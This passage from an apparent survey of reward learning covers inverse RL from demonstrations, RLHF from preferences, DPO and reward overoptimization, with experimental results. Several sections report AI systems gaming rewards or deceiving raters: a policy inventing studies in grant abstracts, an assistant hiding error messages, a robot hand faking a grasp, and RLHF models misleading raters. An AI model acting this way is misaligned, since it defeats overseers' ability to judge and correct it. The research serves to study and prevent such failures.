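R-AIRL won in seven of the nine cases, and SFT won the other two, both with Llama 3.1. Only the gains on school mathematics are large. The other four gains are between 1.7 and 2.5 points, which is about the margin of error. Each R-AIRL figure is also the best of three versions, which scored the reasoning at its last token, every fifteenth token or every token. Scoring every token was risky, and left Qwen2.5 at 38.4% on GSM8K.

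There is good evidence that the R-AIRL critic learned something about quality. When it chose among 16 attempts at a problem, its choices were more accurate than random ones in 26 of 27 tests. It couldn't have relied on authorship, because the same policy wrote all 16 attempts. However, R-AIRL needs a final answer that a program can compare with the expert's. When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, this comparison does nearly the same job as a verifier. Tasks such as writing a poem have no final answer to compare.

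A developer can also restrict the critic's inputs. In PARED, a method from Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the critic receives only eight numbers for each answer: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the answer's length and the shares of five topics. A simple classifier learns how these numbers, their squares and their products differ between the expert's answers and the policy's, and anyone can read its weights.

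The weights helped the researchers find that the policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers. In one run, they fitted the classifier once and left it fixed. It favoured longer answers, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 during training, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Judges preferred this policy to the untrained model in 58% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. When the researchers kept refitting the classifier, answers stayed near 650 tokens and judges preferred the policy in 86% of such comparisons. Removing length from the list worked almost as well, even with a fixed classifier.

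PARED doesn't rely on demonstrations alone, because another AI model supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Wiliński and colleagues checked how much those scores could do without the demonstrations. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, and compared several ways of training it by how often judges preferred the result to the untrained model:

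| Training | Starting from the untrained model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, expert against policy | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| The average of the two AI scores as the reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Without SFT, PARED did no better than the AI scores alone, and worse than SFT. It was most useful as a second stage after SFT on the same demonstrations, though not with every model. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the AI scores alone reached 75.9% after SFT, while PARED reached 61.8%. With only 500 demonstrations, however, PARED did better than SFT (64.6% against 57.9%), and combining the two added little.

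In grant abstracts, authorship can be a poor guide to quality. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health, using a 235-billion-parameter judge. They then showed biomedical experts one real and one generated abstract with the same title and asked which was generated. The experts were wrong 55% of the time, so they couldn't tell the two apart.

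But the policy was given only the title, so it had no research to report. Its abstract about acute kidney injury describes preliminary studies in which the applicants' treatment worked in mice. Real abstracts contain such findings, so inventing one helps an abstract pass as real. An expert who knew that the studies didn't exist would probably prefer an abstract that left them out, but the judge had no way to tell that they were invented.

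### Matching the expert and passing the expert

RARO's poems won 25% of their comparisons with the experts' poems, whereas a policy that matched the experts perfectly would win half. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on human demonstrations and used human judges. They collected transcripts of 2,207 real meetings and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to continue a meeting from partway through. Their critic scores the real continuation against several of the policy's.

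The judges found the method's continuations more useful than those of SFT in 62% of comparisons, and more human-like in 69%. The method's continuations beat what the participants really said in 28% of comparisons on usefulness and 17% on human-likeness. The judges knew roughly how the real meeting had turned out, and were instructed to prefer continuations that went the same way when judging human-likeness. This favoured the real continuation, but the policy still fell well short of the people it learned from.

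Like GAIL, these methods train the policy only to match the expert. If the policy writes an answer better than anything the expert would write, a perfect critic can identify it as the policy's and score it low, and training then moves the policy back towards ordinary expert answers. RARO's critic could in principle prefer the better answer or declare a tie, but its reward is highest when it identifies the expert's answer.

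Human preferences don't have this limit, because a judge can prefer an answer that no expert wrote. Stiennon and colleagues used preferences to train a summarising policy that outperformed its human demonstrators. A critic trained to tell expert answers from the policy's suits a project that only needs to match the experts' usual standard. Exceeding that standard requires a human or automated judge that can recognise better work.

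The critic that provides the reward during training can still help afterwards, by picking the best of several attempts. When RARO's critic chose among 16 attempts at each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter policy rose from about 58% to 68%.

### AI models as experts and judges

Much of this evidence concerns AI models copying other AI models. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers for RARO, and a later version wrote those for RAL. Wiliński and colleagues used AI models as the expert, the scorer and the final judge. An AI expert may be more consistent than a person and closer in style to the policy, which could make its answers easier to learn from. The main human demonstrations are the poems, grant abstracts, meetings and school mathematics solutions.

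A program checked the answers in mathematics and number puzzles, but the results for poetry and PARED depend on an AI judge. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour a certain style or length. On the grant abstracts, five AI judges mistook the policy's text for the real one in 35% of comparisons, while the human experts did so in 55%. For abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 1% and 37%. AI judges evidently detect differences that people miss, so AI and human scores aren't interchangeable. The two agreed more closely on the meetings, where an AI judge preferred Huang and colleagues' method to SFT on usefulness in 65% of comparisons and people did so in 62%.

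### What the same expert hours would buy

None of these five studies compares demonstrations with human preferences when the same amount is spent on human labor. Where they include DPO results, each pair contains an expert's answer and the policy's, and nobody checked that the expert's was better. Huang and colleagues also tried DPO, but it didn't train reliably. They left out standard RLHF because it would have needed many human comparisons of long continuations, and paying for those would have changed the budget. The results show that a developer can train a useful reward without preference labels, but they don't show that spending the same money on labels would have worked less well.

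The better choice probably depends on whether the demonstrations already exist. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write an answer and 10 minutes to compare two. Writing 20,000 answers, about as many as RAL used for the grants, would take 10,000 hours. In that time, experts could make 60,000 comparisons, close to the number that Stiennon and colleagues used. If the answers are already on file, collecting them takes almost no expert time, and the experts can check the results instead.

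A smaller project might have 250 hours, enough for 500 new answers or 1,500 comparisons. PARED's results with 500 demonstrations suggest that so few can help somewhat, although its demonstrations came from an AI model. To find out which kind of data works better for a particular task, the project could divide the hours equally between the two, train one policy on each from the same starting model, and have other experts choose the better answer without knowing which policy wrote it. Those experts should also compare each policy's answers with the original experts' answers, and the instructions should ask which answer is better, not which one a person wrote.

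## Learning a reward from pairwise preferences, and how it goes wrong

A project that has its experts compare attempts must decide which attempts to show them, what to ask and how to turn the answers into a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed a procedure for neural networks that researchers still build on. Its best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that does backflips. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and led to a less elegant flip.

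### From random movements to a backflip

The policy starts out moving at random, and people compare clips of its behavior. The clips have to differ enough for one to be better than the other. Language-model teams get this variety by sampling several answers to the same prompt.

In the 2017 experiments, clips lasted one to two seconds. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Clips can also be too short to follow, which may be why the policy never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert with human comparisons. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show raters whole attempts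 instead, because two segments of a long task such as laying a table may come from different stages.

Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to ask about by training three reward models on different random samples of the collected preferences. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and asked about those the models disagreed on most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, so it makes sense to try random pairs first.

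Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. The wording of the description matters. For a four-legged robot, the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and the resulting policy did better than one trained on comparisons generated from the task's true reward.

Raters could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted the first answer as half a vote for each clip and discarded the second. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) argues against discarding "can't compare" answers, because a rater who can't choose between a fast drive and a safe one has shown where two goals conflict. The paper proposes a model that learns a separate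 reward for each goal and treats "can't compare" as evidence of a conflict. Its contribution is theoretical, but any project can record the two answers separately with no extra effort.

The next step is to fit the reward model by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the rater's answer:

loss = −[μ × log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) × log P(B over A)]

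Here μ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and ½ for a tie, and P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. In the junction example, the reward model predicts that 88% of viewers will prefer waiting for the van, so the loss is 0.13 when a viewer prefers waiting, 2.13 when the viewer prefers pushing in and 1.13 for a tie. Training then changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to μ − P(A over B). The expected answer widens the gap slightly (+0.12), the opposite answer narrows it a lot (−0.88), and a tie narrows it somewhat (−0.38).

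A careless click on an obvious pair could therefore distort the reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.05 + 0.9 × P. No answer then has a predicted probability below 5%, however large the gap.

Comparisons don't determine the reward's scale or zero point, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. They also made all attempts the same length, so that the rule for ending one couldn't reveal the task.

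Reinforcement learning and rating then run at the same time, with raters answering less often as training goes on. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, a policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons on seven Atari games, it matched or beat training on the game's score in some games and fell well short in others.

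### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. RLHF for language models usually rewards good answers but penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The ideal policy for that combined goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(answer) × exp(reward / c), where π_start is the starting model and c is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

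reward(answer) = c × log[π(answer) / π_start(answer)] + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. This is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but the only score it produces is computed from the policy itself. The team has no separate reward model to test before training, to reuse for another policy or to rank the policy's new answers. The last of these uses is what helped in Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

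### When every attempt is bad

If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only one or two of 700 random pairs will include a success. In the other pairs, raters can only rank failures, and the reward model has to extrapolate from those rankings to estimate the reward for success.

Comparisons between failed attempts are still useful. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) simulated raters who skipped a pair whenever both attempts were poor. The resulting reward models predicted held-out choices at least as well as models trained on every pair, but policies trained on those reward models did far worse. Raters should therefore compare bad attempts as well as good ones, and the attempts they are shown should include some good ones.

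Two signs of trouble are a large share of ties and a best attempt that doesn't improve from one round of labelling to the next. Asking raters to reward partial progress can help. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that drives at random rarely scores because it rarely passes another car. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, and Christiano and colleagues' policy did better when trained on these comparisons than the same algorithm did when trained on the game's own score. If raters can't see any progress to reward, the project probably needs demonstrations to get the policy started, as researchers found on Atari games that are hard to explore.

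### Optimising too far

Every reward model overrates some answers and underrates others. A policy optimized for a high score will produce good answers, but also overrated ones. If the errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, only half of any apparent improvement is real.

Random errors of that kind slow the improvement but never reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true quality eventually falls, so the errors must get worse as answers become more unusual. Because human raters would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted smaller reward models to those labels. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

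They measured how far the policy had moved with the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(probability now / probability at the start). Choosing the best of 100 answers, for example, moves a policy by log 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from choosing the best of n answers was close to

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a is the initial rate of improvement and b measures how quickly the errors take over. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain would peak at d = 2.5 and return to zero at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the formula is the same except that log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

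Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same divergence from the starting model as a smaller one. Penalising the policy for moving away from it had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

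DPO doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

More recent work asks how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

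√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K reaches about log M, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks a loss. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. By the same formula, going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by about 3%.

They tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to label comparisons, then training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. Plain log M fitted almost as well, but the gain clearly didn't grow in proportion to M or √M. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy. Gao and colleagues found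 that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than selection to reach the same gain, so a team can't use log M to decide when to stop a training run. The slow growth still suggests that once a team has tens of thousands of comparisons, buying more of the same kind is a poor way to improve the policy.

The learned reward can rise whether or not the answers are actually improving, so people should regularly compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version. If they stop preferring the newer answers, the team should go back to the best version and collect comparisons of the current behaviour before training further.

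### Rewards that track the wrong feature

Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot arms, using 52,326 comparisons per task generated from a known true reward. The models predicted held-out comparisons very well, but policies trained with these reward models often failed.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
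|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, better attempts happened to involve slightly faster joints, so the reward model gave slightly higher rewards for speed. The policy eventually moved the arm much faster than anything in the data, and at that speed the small reward for speed outweighed everything else. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. In another test, reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

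Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the reaching arm. This fix doesn't work if the misleading feature is also relevant to the task. Nearly all the feeding attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon forward predicted success as well as moving it closer to the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Training on attempts that overshot the mouth would have taught the reward model the difference.

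Removing too many inputs from a reward model can also make it fail. When the researchers hid the position of the food from the feeding reward model, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. In the itch-scratching task, adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the right spot helped.

One warning sign is a learned reward that scores the policy's behaviour far above the best attempts in the data. In the reaching task, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the spinning arm and 3.4 for a competent policy. Anyone watching the two would immediately see that this ranking is wrong, which is another reason to keep collecting comparisons during training. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data, but it learned to evade the penalty and did even worse.

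Raters can also give reasons for their preferences. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, had a simulated robot pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training comparisons. A standard reward model couldn't separate the effect of size from that of colour. When the colours were swapped, it scored the correct attempt higher only 54% of the time.

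In this method, each comparison comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents attempts. The reward model splits each attempt into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference while keeping the remainder equal for both attempts. With the colours swapped, accuracy was 82%, and still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

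Hwang and colleagues generated the comparisons and the reasons automatically, so every reason was correct. People may give reasons that sound sensible but weren't why they chose as they did. A designer who already suspects that colour is misleading can instead collect comparisons in which the larger cube is sometimes blue. Reasons are more useful when nobody has thought of the misleading feature, and asking for one on every fourth comparison adds little work.

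### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI assistant that installs software while raters see only a log. A failed installation leaves an error message in the log unless the assistant suppresses it. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user and a hidden one −8, because nobody knows to fix it. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at 0.3 × −8 = −2.4, so they prefer it to the error message. Training then rewards suppressing errors if raters put the chance of a hidden failure below 62.5%.

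If a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, suspicious raters may assume that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can then earn a better rating by printing a long log, even though the raters would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong if the same events always look the same to the rater. Suppose RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to raters. Then the trained policy either makes raters overestimate it more than the best policy does, or gives up real reward so that they underestimate it less, or both. The result also covers DPO, because the error is already in the comparisons.

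A learner can sometimes correct for this if it knows what raters see and what they infer from it. This correction led to the right policy in three of four small tests where standard RLHF chose the wrong one. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could show which the rater would have preferred. Few projects know their raters' beliefs as precisely as the correction requires.

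It is usually easier to show raters more information. In an OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. A project team can test whether hidden information matters by giving a second group of raters the full record for a sample of pairs and counting how many preferences reverse.

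### Raters who accept wrong answers

Full information doesn't help a rater who has no time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to pick the correct one of two answers to a question about a long text, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

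RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. On the reading task, when the reward model had learned from judgements of similar arguments, raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Among the questions that this model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of the answers before and 65.1% after. When the reward model had learned from general chatbot preferences, the error rate on the reading task rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

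The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the raters were in a hurry, so these percentages may not apply to current systems or more careful raters. For programming, the training reward came from two easy tests that imitated how raters check code, not from human comparisons. Still, nobody set out to train a misleading model, and anyone looking only at approval ratings would have thought the training had succeeded.

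The project can easily monitor rater error if it keeps using questions with known answers after the pilot. If raters start to accept more wrong answers during training, the project can pause training and give them more time, tests to run or sources to consult, or use a verifier if one exists. An automatic detector is a less reliable safeguard. Wen and colleagues tried one that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

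### Progress or total reward

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that raters add up the rewards within each clip. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. In one two-step clip it moves towards its destination, and in another it moves away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that raters will split evenly, but most people would choose the first.

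*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that raters respond to regret instead. In this context, regret means how much reward the actions in a clip lost compared with the best ones available. The first clip has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The preference formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A))]

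and it predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip. In tests with human raters, this formula described their choices better than total reward did and led to better learned rewards, although the tests didn't involve deep neural networks. It is also harder to use, because calculating regret requires knowing the best available actions under each candidate reward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learner then mistakes how far a step falls short of the best one for the reward of that step. In the example, a step towards the destination scores 0 and a step away scores −2. This is harmless on the same map, and may even speed up training, but if the destination moves, the old scores mislead the robot, as they did in Fu and colleagues'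 maze.

The two formulas agree if the environment is deterministic and both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the task. Complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so language-model teams can mostly ignore the distinction. It matters for robotics teams that compare short clips with different starting situations, especially if they plan to reuse the reward elsewhere. These teams can check which formula fits their raters by showing them a few pairs of clips with equal total reward but different amounts of progress.

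### Raters who disagree

Suppose half of the courier robot's operators would give up only half a minute to avoid a close pass (λ = 0.5), and the other half would give up four and a half minutes (λ = 4.5). The first group prefers route A and the second prefers route E. If both groups compare every pair of routes equally often, fitting a single reward model gives λ = 2.5, which ranks route C highest. Each operator is then the equivalent of 2 minutes worse off than with their favourite route. That may be a fair compromise, since route A would leave the second group 8 minutes worse off, but it came from the fitting procedure rather than from anyone's decision.

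Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefMoE* that large sets of comparisons contain many such conflicts, and that the same person may also answer the same question differently on another day. Their reward model has four components, called experts, which can learn different standards. Another network sets the weight of each expert for each attempt. When trained on human comparisons, the method performed best on average in each of three sets of simulated tasks, though other methods won on some individual tasks. The weights depend on the attempt and not on who is judging it, so the operators would still share one reward. If the groups should get different behaviour, the project has to record who gave each answer and fit a reward for each group.

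Torne and colleagues reduce the conflict by having raters name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt separately for each one. A single reward model learns to score an attempt on any quality described in words, and the policy takes the scores as inputs. Across four tasks on a real robot arm and two in simulation, this raised performance by 38 percentage points over methods that used only success or failure, or only a single overall preference. A user can also ask the trained policy for faster or more careful behaviour without retraining it.

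Asking separate questions takes more of the raters' time, but it also shows whether they disagree about facts or priorities. If two operators disagree about which trip was faster, one of them has made a mistake, and better instructions or a clock can settle it. If they agree about speed and safety but prefer different trips overall, more comparisons won't settle the disagreement, and the project has to decide whose priorities the robot should follow.

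## Starting with demonstrations and refining with preferences

The most common way to use both kinds of data is to train a policy on demonstrations first and then improve it with preferences. Demonstrations make the policy good enough that some of its attempts succeed, so raters don't have only failures to compare. Their comparisons can then correct the demonstrator's mistakes and account for cases where people want the policy to act differently from how they act themselves. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites evidence that people want self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive.

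### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this order on nine games, building on Christiano and colleagues' method. They hid the game's score from the policy and used it only to measure results and to simulate raters. Training had five steps:

1. An expert game tester played three to nine rounds of each game, which took between 12 and 84 minutes.
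2. The policy learned to value the tester's actions above all others by a fixed margin.
3. The policy played the game, and a rater compared 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
4. The researchers fitted a reward model to these answers, then trained the policy on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the model.
5. The policy practised for 50 million steps on the learned reward. Raters kept comparing clips of its latest play, less often as training went on, until they had given 6,800 labels. The reward model trained on the new labels after every 100,000 steps.

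The policy never stopped imitating. Throughout step 5, the demonstrations stayed in its training data and the margin from step 2 still applied.

The researchers compared this method with imitation alone and with preferences alone. They also tried a version that added 1,000 automatic labels that needed no rater. Each paired a clip from step 3 with a random clip of the tester's play and recorded the tester's as better. Runs used 6,800 labels, or a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In most runs, a program simulated the rater by comparing the clips' game scores. The table gives average scores for runs with this simulated rater and 6,800 labels.

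| Game | Tester | Preferences alone | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

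Policies trained on preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are rare in both games, so two clips of unskilled play nearly always tie at zero. In Q*bert, the policy did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 preference labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single round, helped a lot in the games where demonstrations were needed, and half helped about as much as the full set.

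Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At the researchers' estimate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, so an hour of demonstrations saves about three and a half hours overall if it replaces half the labels.

Adding preferences also improved on imitation alone in seven of the nine games, with only about 1,000 comparisons. However, the policy's average score was higher than the tester's only in Pong, Enduro and Breakout, and Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only in the first two. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy scored less than a tenth as much as the tester.

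Part of the shortfall arises because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. The label is the same whether a 10-point clip loses to one worth 11 points or one worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to resurface. The researchers attribute this partly to comparisons that failed to convey how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies.

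### When the two kinds of data conflict

In Private Eye, adding preferences to demonstrations made the policy much worse than imitation alone. Most pairs were ties, so the reward model had few informative labels, and training on its scores probably moved the policy away from a good imitation. Automatic labels that marked the tester's play as better recovered much of the lost performance.

Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a driving game that the tester played fairly poorly. The policy could easily drive better, but the imitation margin kept pulling it back toward the tester's play. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the margin, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the policy still depended on the demonstrations in those two games.

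Automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout. A strong player knocks a gap in the wall and sends the ball through it to bounce around behind the wall. The tester never did this, yet every automatic label marked the tester's play as the better example.

A team can check for the problems seen in Enduro and Breakout by having people compare the policy's attempts with the demonstrations. Once people usually prefer the policy's attempts, it makes sense to reduce the pressure to imitate and to stop labelling demonstrations as better. If people still prefer the demonstrations, the team should keep both the imitation pressure and the labels.

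### Human raters who try to help

In some runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning did the comparisons. Their labels worked about as well as the simulated ones in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' labels were mistakes, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also favoured behaviour that seemed useful but didn't score points. In Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by missing on purpose and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, even though dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive.

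Rewarding partial progress can help, as Christiano and colleagues found in Enduro, but it can also trap a policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. This happened when Ibarz and colleagues' contractors favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance about where to explore. Raters should therefore judge results where they can see them, and the project should monitor how the policy behaves when it is rewarded for effort.

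### Frozen reward models

To test whether a reward model can be reused, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained with fresh labels, and it did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the policy had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

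Fresh labels correct this kind of reward hacking. When a policy starts to exploit a loophole, raters see clips of the exploit and mark them down, and the reward model learns from these labels to stop rewarding it. Scores sometimes dipped during normal training too, while the learned reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. A new policy can find loopholes the first one never tried, so a project that reuses a reward model should plan to collect more labels.

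The repair works only if raters can recognise the exploit. That is fairly easy when a game character repeats a pointless movement. The repair would not have worked for OpenAI's robot hand, which only appeared to grasp the object, or for the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' raters accepted.

### Demonstrations as a prior over rewards

On Atari, demonstrations mainly trained the policy. Palan and colleagues used them to learn about the reward instead, in a method for robots called DemPref. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keep a probability for every possible set of weights w. Each piece of data changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

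new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(data | w)

The robot first uses the demonstrations to turn equal probabilities over possible rewards into a rough *prior*, or starting belief. It then asks for comparisons, choosing each one to be as informative as possible given that belief.

For example, suppose the courier robot's operator would give up λ minutes to avoid one close pass, and λ has five possible values. She demonstrates route C, then says that she prefers A to E. The robot assumes β = 1 for both the demonstration and the preference.

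| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2.5 | λ = 3.5 | λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the demonstration of C | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| After she prefers A to E | 14% | 47% | 38% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The demonstration makes the middle values more likely, and the comparison nearly rules out the top two. The robot can now ask a question that separates 1.5 from 2.5.

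Palan and colleagues tested the method with simulated people on three tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with a Fetch robot arm. With one demonstration and 10 questions, the learned weights were as close to the true ones as they were with preferences alone after 30 questions for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm in two ways: with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The arm had to reach a target, stay low and avoid an obstacle. People judged that the arm did the task better after the second kind of training, and they preferred that method. The reward from five demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In a test where the obstacle stood closer, some of the arms trained on that reward didn't try to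 reach the target.

The demonstrations were hard to give. Even someone with extensive experience controlling robots gave a choppy demonstration that stopped short of the target, according to Stanford AI Lab, where the team worked. Still, people did not rate the combined method as easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to find each question, or 11 minutes for all 15, and one participant said that five demonstrations took less time overall.

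### Why extra demonstrations can slow learning

Three demonstrations worked better than one on the spacecraft task, but on the driving task they helped only during the first 10 questions. On the arm task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which extends DemPref, explains that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the robot's estimate on the wrong weights.

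Suppose the courier operator's true λ is 1.5, so her best route is B, but a clumsy remote control leads her to demonstrate D. After one such demonstration, the robot's probability for λ = 1.5 falls from 20% to 5%. After three, it is about 0.14%. The robot treats the three demonstrations as independent evidence, although the same clumsy control caused them all, and the comparisons that follow have to correct its mistaken confidence. Assuming a low β for demonstrations or asking for only one reduces the problem. Both DemPref studies found that a single demonstration reliably sped up learning on all three tasks.

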